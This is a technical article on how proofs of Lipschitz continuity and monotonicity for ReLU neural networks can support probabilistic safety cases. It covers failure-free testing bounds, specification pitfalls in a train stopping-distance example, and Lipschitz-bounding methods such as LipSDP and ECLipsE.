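# Using proofs of Lipschitz continuity and monotonicity for neural networks in a probabilistic safety argument

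## The two properties, the failure probability and the safety case

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer fits to examples during training. Engineers use these networks to recognise road signs, estimate distances and steer vehicles, and in many of these uses a wrong output can injure someone. Before such a system enters service, its developer normally has to show a regulator or another assessor that it is safe enough. This often includes a numerical estimate of how often the *learned component* (the trained network together with the processing of its inputs and outputs) will fail in use.

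Analysts usually estimate that frequency by testing. For some networks, they can also prove Lipschitz continuity, which means that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. For others, they can prove monotonicity, which means that the output moves in only one direction as a given input rises. Neither proof gives a failure frequency, so a safety argument that relies on one of them needs a further step to derive the frequency.

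### A network as a piecewise linear function

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, without loops and without memory of earlier inputs. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights and adds constants. Hidden layers, i.e., all layers except the last, then apply a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write a network with d hidden layers as

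f = T₍d+1₎ ∘ σ ∘ T₍d₎ ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ T₍1₎

where each T is a multiplication by weights followed by an addition of constants, and σ applies the ReLU to every number in the layer.

Each unit either passes its value on or outputs zero. For a fixed set of active units, only multiplications by constants and additions remain, so the network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The inputs that share one pattern of active units form a region with flat boundaries, and the affine pieces meet at those boundaries without a jump. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) points out that the same holds for convolutional layers and skip connections, because these are also linear mappings.

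Stargalla and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers of three units each. For the input (2, 3), the first layer produces 2, 3 and 0, the second produces 1, 3 and 0, and the output is 1 − 3 + 0 = −2. The same units are active wherever y > x > 0, and the output there is −x. Over the rest of the plane the output is either 0 or −y, and the network simplifies to f(x, y) = max(−y, min(0, −x)).

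Networks of practical size cannot be simplified in this way. The number of linear pieces may grow exponentially with the number of layers, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023). Stargalla and colleagues prove that, with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one piece is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Proving something about the whole function therefore requires methods that avoid listing its pieces.

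### Lipschitz continuity and monotonicity

A function f is Lipschitz continuous on a set of inputs D if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′ in D,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

The double bars measure distance, and the value of L depends on the choice of distance and of D. The smallest L that works is the *Lipschitz constant*. Any number that an analyst has proved to be at least as large is a *Lipschitz bound*. For example, if a car never exceeds 100 km/h, its position on a road can change by at most 50 km in half an hour.

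For a ReLU network with one output, the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope among the network's affine pieces. A straight line between two inputs crosses finitely many pieces, and on each piece the output changes by at most that piece's slope times the distance covered. The total change therefore cannot exceed the steepest slope times the whole distance. In the example above, the pieces 0, −x and −y have slopes of 0, 1 and 1 in Euclidean distance, so the Lipschitz constant over the whole plane is 1.

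A function is *monotone* in one of its inputs if the output never falls (or never rises) when that input rises and the others stay fixed. For an output that never falls, the condition is

f(x₁, …, xᵢ + t, …, xₘ) ≥ f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₘ) for every t ≥ 0,

as long as both inputs lie in D. Postage behaves in this way, since a heavier parcel never costs less to send. The example network is monotone in both x and y, because its output never rises when either of them does. Its weights include positive and negative numbers, so their signs alone would not have revealed this. The two properties are independent of each other. Postage jumps at the boundary between two weight bands and is not Lipschitz continuous, while the altitude of a hilly road changes gradually but goes both up and down.

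These properties matter for safety because conventional software generally lacks them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, observe that engineers in other fields can build a part to withstand more stress than it will meet and trust it under milder conditions. That reasoning requires continuous behaviour and an identifiable stress factor. Software normally has neither, and a tiny change of input can produce an entirely different result. A Lipschitz bound provides the continuity, and an input in which the network is monotone can serve as the stress factor.

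Suppose a network's output must stay below 10, a test gave 9.6, and the network has a proven Lipschitz bound of 2. Then no input less than 0.2 away from the tested one can produce an output of 10. If the output never falls as speed rises, a passing test at 80 km/h also covers every lower speed, provided the other inputs stay the same. Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound must be small to be useful. With a bound of 2,000, the test that gave 9.6 would cover a distance of only 0.0002. In a classifier, the scores for each class are continuous, but the label can still change abruptly when one score overtakes another.

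### Demands, operational profile and probability of failure

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses "failure" to mean a situation in which the system no longer performs its intended function. The best way to count failures depends on the system. Engineers count them per demand for a system that acts only when called upon, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, and per hour for one in continuous control, such as flight-control software. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) treats each image that reaches a classifier as a demand.

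The *operational profile*, Q below, is the probability distribution of the inputs that the component meets in use. The *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the probability that the component fails on an input drawn from that profile. For a finite set of possible inputs,

pfd = Σ Q(x) · 1[the component fails on x],

where the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues count every wrong label as a failure, which makes the pfd equal to the classifier's expected error rate in use. A safety analysis may justify a narrower definition. Reading a stop sign as a give-way sign is plainly dangerous, while many other confusions have no effect on what the vehicle does.

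The pfd of a trained network describes uncertainty about when an input that triggers a failure will arrive. It can therefore change with the operational profile even if the network's weights stay the same. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites this uncertainty as the standard justification for software reliability figures, but objects to such figures because software returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. Standards also differ on these figures. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, accepts statistical evaluation of software, while DO-178C, the aviation software standard, does not allow developers to derive failure rates from the level of rigour applied in development.

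### What failure-free testing supports

Suppose that a component has a pfd of p and that testers present it with n demands, each drawn independently from the operational profile. The probability that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes, the 95% upper bound on the pfd is the value of p at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

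The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* also derives the exact bound, for small clinical trials in which no patient suffers a given adverse event.

Claiming a pfd below 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence therefore takes 299,572 failure-free demands, or about 300,000. At 99% confidence, the factor rises from 3 to 4.6 and the number of demands to about 460,000, in line with the general rule in Ladkin's *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015). An informative annex to IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, lists the same 300,000 demands for the standard's highest safety integrity level. That level covers pfds from 10⁻⁵ up to 10⁻⁴, so the annex uses the stricter limit. A claim of just under 10⁻⁴ would need only 30,000 demands.

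At one demand a minute, day and night, 300,000 demands take about seven months. Testing to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ would take some 5,700 years. After a single failure, a claim of 10⁻⁵ can still be supported, but the required total rises to roughly 474,000 demands, provided that nobody alters the component. If the developers retrain the network to remove the fault, they have a new component and must restart the count.

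The numbers also depend on assumptions about the test. Ladkin requires that the test inputs follow the same distribution as those in future use, that someone detects every failure, and that earlier runs do not influence later ones. Daniels and Tudor illustrate the last point with a program that works 65,535 times and fails on the next run because its 16-bit counter overflows. A feed-forward network cannot fail in this way because it has no memory, but a filter that averages its last ten outputs could. Daniels and Tudor also object that the environment keeps changing, which applies fully to networks.

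Independent demands are also hard to obtain from a camera. At 30 frames per second, a camera delivers 300,000 images in under three hours, but consecutive frames are nearly identical and can hardly count as separate demands. Zhao and colleagues mention a belief that dependence between demands has a negligible effect when failures are rare, and add that this needs further study. It seems unsafe to rely on this belief for frames from a single drive.

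### Three statements that are easily confused

Assessors encounter three kinds of statement about a learned component that can all sound like "the component is safe to a high degree" but differ in what varies.

A **universal statement** covers every input in a set. An example is "for every speed from 0 to 130 km/h and every load up to the legal limit, the estimated braking distance never falls when the speed rises". Such a statement involves no probability. A proof can establish it, and one counterexample refutes it, however unlikely that input is in practice.

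A **statement of probability over inputs** concerns the operational profile. An example is "the estimated braking distance is dangerously short on at most one demand in 100,000". Failing inputs may well exist, but the statement is still true if they are rare enough. It can become false if the vehicle moves to a country with icier roads.

A **statement of confidence over the test sample** concerns the method used to derive a bound. At a confidence level of 95%, at least 95 out of 100 test campaigns run in the same way would produce a true bound. The pfd is a fixed number, while the demands in the sample vary from campaign to campaign. More testing at the same confidence level lowers the bound that a test record without failures supports, but doesn't change the pfd.

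The limit on the error probability and the confidence in that limit often appear in a single formula. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) propose guarantees of the form P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ, where err is the probability of an error over operational inputs, ε is the limit on it, and 1 − δ is the confidence. A claim of "99.999% reliability" is impossible to assess if it does not separate the limit from the confidence.

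Confidence is also not the probability that the claim is true, although Ladkin explains 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that it is. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which is a distribution describing what the assessor believed about the pfd before testing. If the prior is uniform, so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally credible, the probability that the pfd is below p after n failure-free demands is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, which is practically the same as the confidence level. Ladkin's explanation is then harmless, but only if the assessor can defend the uniform prior, and Zhao and colleagues warn that such a prior may make the result dangerously optimistic.

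### The safety case and the step from proof to probability

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a combination of evidence and a clear, defensible argument for a claim about the safety of a system in a particular operating context. The claim might be that the pfd of a component is below 10⁻⁵ on the roads where the operator will use it. The evidence might include test records, a study of those roads and a *certificate*, which is a proof that the network has a stated property, or data from which someone can check such a proof. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing such arguments, claims appear as goals, and strategies break these down into smaller goals until a piece of evidence supports each one. The diagram also records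 the assumptions and context on which the claim depends.

The argument has a gap if its claim is a probability over inputs and its evidence is a universal statement about slopes or directions. For example, a network that outputs zero for every input is monotone in every input and has a Lipschitz constant of 0, the best possible value. If it were used to estimate braking distance, it would be wrong on every demand from a moving vehicle, so its pfd would be close to 1 even though both properties could be proved.

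Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about proofs of local robustness, which show that a classifier keeps its label for all inputs close to a given one. They argue that such proofs can support low-level claims but cannot by themselves justify the safety of a whole system. Bensalem and colleagues go further and call a deterministic guarantee, meaning a complete absence of failures, infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain. Their argument is persuasive for a perception system on an open road, but it does not count against a proof of a Lipschitz bound, which can be sound on its stated domain without implying an absence of failures.

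Two further pieces of knowledge close the gap. One connects the outputs to the truth, e.g., trusted correct values at known inputs, so that the proven property excludes failure throughout some set of inputs. That set is the *certified region*, C. The other is the probability that an input in use falls outside C, the *uncertified mass*. If the proof and its assumptions hold (and an assessor must keep some doubt about both), every failure lies outside C, and therefore

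pfd ≤ Q(inputs outside C).

The left-hand side is the number that the safety case needs. The right-hand side depends on the operational profile, and the network's weights contain no information about that profile. As late as 2021, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* reported that no dedicated reliability model took account of both the operational profile and evidence of robustness. Developers usually have to estimate the profile from a sample of recorded inputs, so the resulting bound on the pfd carries a confidence level even when the proof behind it is exact.

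## Choosing and stating the property to be proved

### From the hazard to the property

Finding the right property to prove is one of the hardest problems in neural network verification and the least discussed, according to the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021). Safety engineers can usually say what the whole system must do. For example, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, requires an automatic emergency braking system to always keep a moving vehicle a minimum distance from every obstacle. The network in that system only detects and classifies objects in camera images, and Seshia and colleagues consider such perceptual tasks very hard, if not impossible, to specify formally. Analysts therefore work back from the hazard to a property that covers only part of what the network must do.

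Suppose a train's on-board computer uses a learned component to estimate the stopping distance from two inputs: the speed v, from 0 to 80 m/s, and the deceleration b that the brakes can deliver, from 0.8 to 1.2 m/s². The hazard is that the train passes a stop signal, which can happen if the estimate is too short and the computer brakes too late. An estimate that is too long delays the train but does not endanger it. If the computer adds 200 m to every estimate, the component fails when its estimate is more than 200 m below the true distance.

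Engineers can compare the estimate with trusted distances at only a limited number of inputs, so they also have to rule out a sudden drop in the estimate between those inputs. A Lipschitz bound limits the size of any drop but still allows the estimate to fall somewhat as the train goes faster. Monotonicity in speed prevents that fall, although the estimate could still stay flat while the true distance grows by a kilometre.

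### Norm and units

A Lipschitz bound means little until the analyst names the norm, which is the way of measuring the distance between two input points. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance, and the maximum norm is the largest difference in any single variable. A linear function with slopes of 3 and 4 in its two variables has a Lipschitz constant of 5 in the Euclidean norm and 7 in the maximum norm, because the maximum norm lets both variables change by the full distance at once. With m variables, switching from the Euclidean to the maximum norm can multiply the constant by up to √m, which is 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

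The maximum norm suits sensors that each have their own tolerance. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) uses it for both inputs and outputs. Neither norm fits images well, because a slight rotation can change many pixels a lot while leaving the scene the same. Seshia and colleagues suggest measuring similarity by features of the scene, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians. This requires a model of how a scene becomes an image, and they describe existing work on such models as very preliminary.

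Units can also cause errors, because developers usually scale each input before training, for example so that speeds from 0 to 80 m/s become numbers from 0 to 1. If a tool then proves that the output changes by at most 50 m per unit of scaled speed, the bound in physical units is 50/80 = 0.625 m per m/s. The deceleration range is only 0.4 m/s² wide, so for that input the same scaled bound equals 125 m per m/s². An engineer who mistakes the scaled number for a physical one overstates the effect of speed by a factor of 80, which is not dangerous, but also understates the effect of deceleration by a factor of 2.5, which is dangerous.

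Physical units also allow a plausibility check. At constant deceleration b, the stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2b). Its slope with respect to speed is v/b, which reaches 100 m per m/s at 80 m/s with the weakest brakes. With a bound of 0.625 m per m/s, the estimate could vary by only 50 m over the whole speed range, while the true distance rises from 0 to 4,000 m. Such a bound might suit a component that makes small corrections to the result of a formula, but proving it for a component that estimates the whole distance would show that the component is wrong. A specification should therefore never require a bound well below the true slope of the quantity that the component estimates.

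Analysts can avoid converting values by hand if they include the scaling in the specification. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a specification language for writing safety conditions in units such as metres and defining the normalisation alongside them. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, uses this language to combine the network with its normalisation, so that every property refers to the original clinical inputs. The specification loads the normalisation statistics from external files, so someone still has to check that the deployed component uses the same files.

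### The domain and the number of bounds

Much verification work concerns local properties, which hold in a small region around one recorded input. Boetius and Leue object that these regions cover the input space only sparsely and that local properties guarantee nothing about inputs far from the known ones. A safety argument needs the property to hold throughout the *operating domain*, the set of inputs for which an assessor approves the component and to which the proof applies. This domain is often a box, defined by a range for each input variable.

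A single bound for the whole box must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in it. Below 20 m/s, the slope of the true stopping distance is at most 25 m per m/s, a quarter of the maximum, so separate bounds for several speed bands can be much tighter. To bound the change in output between two inputs in different bands, the analyst draws a straight line between them, multiplies each band's bound by the length of the line inside that band, and adds the results. The whole line must lie inside the domain, which it may not do if the domain has gaps.

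The analyst can also state one bound for each input:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L₁ · |x₁ − x₁′| + … + Lₘ · |xₘ − xₘ′|.

For the formula v²/(2b), these bounds are 100 m per m/s of speed and 5,000 m per m/s² of deceleration, or 8,000 m and 2,000 m per scaled unit. A single constant in the maximum norm has to cover simultaneous changes in both inputs, so it is 10,000 m per scaled unit. If two inputs differ only in deceleration, by 0.01 m/s², the separate bounds limit the change in output to 50 m, while the single constant permits 250 m, which is more than the whole allowance. Separate bounds require more proofs, but a brake engineer can judge each bound in familiar units.

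### Which inputs must be monotone

In the train example, the estimate should never fall when the speed rises and never rise when the available deceleration b rises. Input scaling can reverse a direction. For example, if the developers feed the network 1/b instead of b, the estimate must not fall when that input rises. The analyst should require monotonicity only where the direction is certain and the safety argument will use it.

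The condition that the other inputs stay fixed is essential. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, builds it into the definition by comparing only inputs that differ in one coordinate. The condition becomes awkward when inputs depend on each other. If a component receives both the speed and the kinetic energy of the train, one cannot change in practice while the other stays fixed, so the specification should describe a joint change. Wurm mentions a more general type of rule that orders inputs by linear combinations, which would allow a requirement on total mass when passengers and cargo are separate inputs.

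Exact monotonicity may also be stricter than necessary to address the hazard. Wurm notes that trained networks typically fail a related exact requirement, that a secret input must not influence the output, and that the violations are far too small to matter. The analyst can instead allow the output to fall by up to a small amount τ, so that f(x′) ≥ f(x) − τ whenever x′ has a higher speed than x and the same deceleration. A τ of 1 m would hardly matter beside an allowance of 200 m, but the safety argument has to subtract it.

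### Scores and margins of a classifier

A Lipschitz bound for a classifier must apply to its scores, because the predicted class of any useful classifier jumps at decision boundaries. Boetius and Leue point out that requiring the same class for any two inputs less than a distance ε apart would force the network to give the same output everywhere. Any two inputs in a connected domain can be joined by a series of steps shorter than ε, and if the class never changes at a step, both inputs have the same class.

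The relevant quantity is the *margin*, the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If L is a Lipschitz bound for every score, the difference between two scores can change by at most 2L times the distance the input moves. With a margin of 3 and an L of 5, the decision stays correct for all inputs less than 0.3 away. A bound proved directly for the score differences is often smaller than 2L. A Lipschitz bound is informative only relative to the margins, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both by ten and changes no decision.

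*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) keeps a requirement on the class but applies it only where the network is confident. If the confidence at one input exceeds a threshold κ, every sufficiently close input must receive the same class. Confidence is the largest output of the softmax function, which converts the network's scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The method can also search for the lowest κ at which a network satisfies the requirement. The confidence threshold removes the problem at the boundaries between classes, but a network can be confidently wrong over a wide region and still satisfy the requirement.

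Monotonicity applies directly to classes with a natural order. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues) gives the example of a model that rates a criminal's risk of reoffending as low, medium or high, and requires that the rating never falls when the number of felonies rises. Road signs have no such order, so the requirement must concern the difference between two classes' scores. If the requirement were only that one score rises, another could rise faster and change the decision.

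### Why these properties need no labels

Verification tools typically check a condition on a single input and its output, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes. Lipschitz continuity and monotonicity compare two inputs and their outputs. Computer scientists call such requirements *hyperproperties*, a term Clarkson and Schneider introduced in *Hyperproperties* (2009) for requirements such as secure information flow, where a violation cannot be detected from one run of a program. Lipschitz continuity and monotonicity are *two-safety* properties, which means that a pair of runs is enough to refute them. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a bank's credit model, where one run can violate the rule that a person with no income should not get a loan, but it takes two runs to violate the rule that someone who was refused a loan should still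 be refused after a fall in income.

A tool can check a two-safety property by searching over pairs of inputs to two copies of the network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a standard language for verification queries, supports this by allowing one query to apply a network several times.

Analysts can prove Lipschitz continuity and monotonicity without labelled examples because neither property refers to the correct output. Correctness is harder to prove. *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) defines it in terms of the difference between the network's output and the ground truth the network is meant to approximate, and notes that this ground truth is generally not available from the input alone.

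The absence of labels also explains why the two properties cannot establish correctness. Subtracting 1,000 m from every output of an estimator f leaves its Lipschitz constant unchanged and keeps it monotone in the same inputs, because the 1,000 m cancels whenever two outputs are compared. Yet even if f were exact, the new estimator would be 1,000 m too low on every demand. Similarly, exchanging the labels "stop" and "give way" in a sign classifier leaves every bound on a score difference unchanged. The network from the previous section that always outputs zero is an extreme case of the same problem.

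### Errors in the specification

A proof establishes the formula the analyst wrote, which may differ from what the analyst meant. Delseny and colleagues show how easily this happens with words by citing a dictionary that defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs.

A mathematical formula can also misstate the intended property. Boetius and Leue set out to formalise the requirement that an output may not increase when one input increases. Their printed formula omits the condition that the other inputs stay fixed, so it compares all pairs in which that input is equal or higher in the second member. The corresponding formula for the train would require the estimated stopping distance of a faster train to be at least as long as that of a slower one, whatever their brakes. But a train at 60 m/s with a deceleration of 0.8 m/s² needs 2,250 m to stop, while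 one at 62 m/s with 1.2 m/s² needs only about 1,600 m. For two trains at the same speed, the formula applies in both directions, so their estimates would have to be equal and the brakes could have no effect on them.

Analysts soon notice an error of this kind because almost every useful network fails the check. A specification that is too weak is harder to notice. If the domain's conditions contradict each other, the domain is empty and every property holds on it. Analysts can look for both errors by trying the specification on simple functions with known answers. The formula v²/(2b) should pass, and a function that decreases as speed increases should fail.

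The most serious error is to require a direction that the real quantity does not follow. Suppose that the developers add brake temperature as an input and require that the estimate never falls when the temperature rises, because hot brakes lose grip. Some brake materials also grip poorly when cold, so the true distance might fall from 2,300 m with cold brakes to 2,000 m at working temperature before it rises again. If a network meets the requirement and is exact at working temperature, its estimate for cold brakes must be at most 2,000 m, which is at least 300 m too short and exceeds the allowance.

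Asking a brake engineer whether the direction of each input's effect ever reverses while the other inputs stay the same could prevent this. Recorded stops provide a second check. If each measured distance is accurate to within 20 m, a fall of more than 40 m between two stops that differ only in temperature refutes the requirement. In practice the other inputs never match exactly, and a speed difference of 0.1 m/s alone can account for 10 m. A plot of distance against temperature is less reliable, because drivers may go more slowly in freezing weather, which would hide the effect of cold brakes.

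The same records can refute a Lipschitz requirement. If two stops from 70 and 72 m/s with equal deceleration differ in length by 180 m, the true slope is at least (180 − 40)/2 = 70 m per m/s, and an accurate network cannot meet a limit of 50. Records cannot confirm either property, because the trend may reverse where nobody has measured.

Once a network exists, Christakis and colleagues' testing tool provides another check that takes little effort and can be run before anyone attempts a proof. The analyst writes the property in the tool's specification language, Nomos, and the tool generates related inputs, runs the network on them and reports violations. If it finds any, an expert has to decide whether the network or the specification is wrong. In the brake example, a network trained on accurate records would probably violate the requirement between cold and working temperature, and the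 developers should then correct the specification rather than the network.

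## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a network

After fixing the norm, the units and the domain, the analyst needs a proven upper bound L on the network's Lipschitz constant. The analyst can calculate the exact constant of a very small network by hand, which makes such a network useful for evaluating the methods that larger networks require.

### A two-unit network by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden ReLU units:

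f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Each unit is either active or inactive, so there can be at most four affine pieces. All four occur.

| First unit | Second unit | f on this piece | Slope (Euclidean) | Example input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x₁ + 2x₂ | √5 ≈ 2.24 | (1, 0) |
| active | inactive | 2x₁ + x₂ | √5 ≈ 2.24 | (0, 1) |
| inactive | active | −x₁ + x₂ | √2 ≈ 1.41 | (0, −1) |
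| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 | (−1, 0) |

The steepest slope is √5, so the Lipschitz constant over the whole plane is about 2.24.

The general method that needs the least computation multiplies the largest factors by which the layers can stretch a change, without examining the pieces separately. For a weight matrix in Euclidean distance, this factor is the spectral norm, or largest singular value. The first-layer matrix W₁ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, −1) and a spectral norm of 2.303. The second-layer matrix W₂ is the single row (1, −1), with a norm of √2 ≈ 1.414. The ReLU never enlarges a difference, so it contributes a factor of 1. The product is 3.26, which is a valid bound but 46% too high.

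The product is too high because it assumes that the worst cases of both layers coincide. The first layer stretches a change most when the input moves in the direction (0.96, 0.29). The sums entering the two units then rise by 2.20 and 0.67 per unit of distance, but the second layer subtracts one from the other, so the output changes by only 1.54. The second layer responds most when the two hidden values move by equal amounts in opposite directions. With both units active, this happens when only x₂ changes, but the first layer then stretches the change by only 1.41, and the output changes by 2. The output changes most in the direction (1, 2), by 2.24 per unit of distance.

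Every further layer can add another mismatch, and the errors multiply. If ten stages each overestimated by a factor of 1.46, the product would be about 43 times too large. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) reports a product of 3.07 × 10¹⁰ for a network with 30 layers of 128 units, although the slope at the centre of the test region was 0.0015. Comparing these two numbers exaggerates the error, because the slope at one point is only a lower limit on the constant, but a bound of 30 billion is still too large for any safety argument to use.

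### Cheap improvements on the product

Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, analyse several bounds that use only the weight matrices. One of them, due to Combettes and Pesquet, writes the slope of each unit as (1 + z)/2, where z lies between −1 and 1. For one hidden layer, the slope of the network then splits into two halves, which gives

L ≤ ½ ‖W₂W₁‖ + ½ ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

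The first half multiplies the matrices before taking the norm, so opposing weights can cancel. In the example, W₂W₁ is (1, 2) and the bound is ½ (2.24 + 3.26) ≈ 2.75. But the formula has 2^ℓ terms for a network with ℓ hidden layers, or over a billion terms for 30 hidden layers. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests with 40 units per layer, this method did not finish within ten minutes once the network had 20 layers.

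Pintore and Després also propose a bound for the maximum norm that takes little more computation than the product of the layer norms. They replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the matrices and take the norm of the result. For the two-unit network this gives 5, while the product of the layer norms gives 6 and the true constant is 3.

### Semidefinite programming

LipSDP, a method that Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019, gives a much tighter bound. It relies on the fact that the slope of the ReLU activation function between any two points lies between 0 and 1.

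Compare two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δvᵢ be the resulting difference in the sum entering unit i and Δhᵢ the difference in the unit's output. Because of the slope limits, Δhᵢ always lies between 0 and Δvᵢ, so

Δhᵢ · (Δvᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0.

The analyst may multiply each of these inequalities by a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and add them up. Suppose that some choice of weights satisfies

L² ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δh‖² − 2 Σ λᵢ Δhᵢ (Δvᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0

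for all vectors Δx and Δh, with Δv = W₁Δx. For real pairs of inputs the sum is never negative, so ‖W₂Δh‖² ≤ L² ‖Δx‖². Since W₂Δh is the change in output, L is a Lipschitz bound.

The left-hand side is a quadratic form, and it is never negative exactly when the matrix

[ L²I, −W₁ᵀΛ ; −ΛW₁, 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂ ]

has no negative eigenvalue. The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks, I is the identity matrix, and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the weights λᵢ. Finding the smallest L² and the matching weights is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist.

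For the two-unit network, the best weights are λ₁ = 9/8 and λ₂ = 9/2, and the bound is L = 9/4 = 2.25. The proof fits on one line, because with these numbers the quadratic form equals

(81/16) · [(Δx₁ − (4Δh₁ + 8Δh₂)/9)² + (Δx₂ − (2Δh₁ − 8Δh₂)/9)²],

which cannot be negative. Anyone can multiply this out and compare the coefficients without trusting the solver that found the weights. The two weights and the value of L are therefore a certificate in the full sense.

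The result is 0.6% above the true constant. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) points out that the matrix inequality is a sufficient condition, so the program does not generally return the exact constant. In this example, an exact proof would need λ₁ = 5/4 for the piece where both units are active and λ₁ = 1 for the piece where only the first is active, but the program must use one value for both.

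For deeper networks, the sum contains one term per hidden unit, and the matrix gains a row of blocks for each layer. For other activation functions, only the slope limits change. With limits α and β, the basic inequality becomes (Δhᵢ − αΔvᵢ)(βΔvᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0. Giving all units in a layer the same weight can save time. This variant, LipSDP-Layer, yields a bound of about 2.57 for the example, compared with 2.25 for LipSDP-Neuron, which uses one weight per unit.

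The matrix grows with the total number of neurons, which Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) observe for semidefinite certificates in general in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*. Xu and Sivaranjani describe the computational complexity as exponential in the number of layers, while ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, describe the semidefinite step in their training method as cubic in the number of activation functions. The cubic figure fits the theory better, since solvers handle semidefinite programs in polynomial time. Either way, standard LipSDP exceeded the 60-minute limit in Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on networks with 30 to 70 layers, and they could include it only by splitting each network into blocks of ten layers and multiplying the resulting bounds.

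### The error in the original LipSDP

The 2019 paper also offered a tighter version in which Λ was not diagonal. It added inequalities for pairs of units, on the reasoning that all units apply the same function. For a single input this is correct: the slope of the ReLU between the sum entering unit 1 and the sum entering unit 2 also lies between 0 and 1. But LipSDP compares two inputs, and for the differences between them the paired inequality would read

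(Δh₁ − Δh₂) · [(Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δh₁ − Δh₂)] ≥ 0,

which can be false. Suppose the sum entering the first unit rises from 1 to 2 and the sum entering the second from −3 to −1. Then Δv₁ = 1, Δv₂ = 2, Δh₁ = 1 and Δh₂ = 0, and the left-hand side is −2.

The paired inequality can produce a false bound. For example, g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. Any change in x alters both ReLU inputs by the same amount, so Δv₁ − Δv₂ = 0 and the paired inequality reduces to −(Δh₁ − Δh₂)² ≥ 0. This implies that the output can never change, so the program wrongly gives a Lipschitz constant of 0 for a function whose slope reaches 1.

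Pauli and colleagues reported counterexamples to the full-matrix version, and ul Abdeen and colleagues note that a diagonal Λ avoids them. The diagonal version is sound because each of its terms uses only the slope limits of a single unit, and those limits hold for every pair of inputs. An assessor who receives a LipSDP result should therefore check which version produced it. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer are sound, but a bound from the full-matrix version is not proved, even if it happens to be correct.

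### Layer-by-layer methods for deep networks

In the LipSDP matrix, each layer's blocks overlap only with those of the neighbouring layers. *ECLipsE* (2024) uses this structure to replace the large optimisation problem with one small problem per layer. The algorithm eliminates the layers in order, like variables in a system of equations, keeping all the information it needs about earlier layers in a single matrix. It chooses the weights λᵢ of each layer before processing the later ones, so it may miss the best combination and give a looser bound. The bound is still valid, because any non-negative weights that satisfy the inequality give a valid bound. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces the small optimisation problems with explicit formulas.

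Xu and Sivaranjani's newer algorithm, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, also uses information about the region of interest, which is a ball of inputs with a given centre and radius. For each unit, it bounds how far the incoming sum can move within the ball. If the sum stays positive, the ReLU's slope is 1, and if it stays negative, the slope is 0. The remaining units keep the full range of slopes from 0 to 1.

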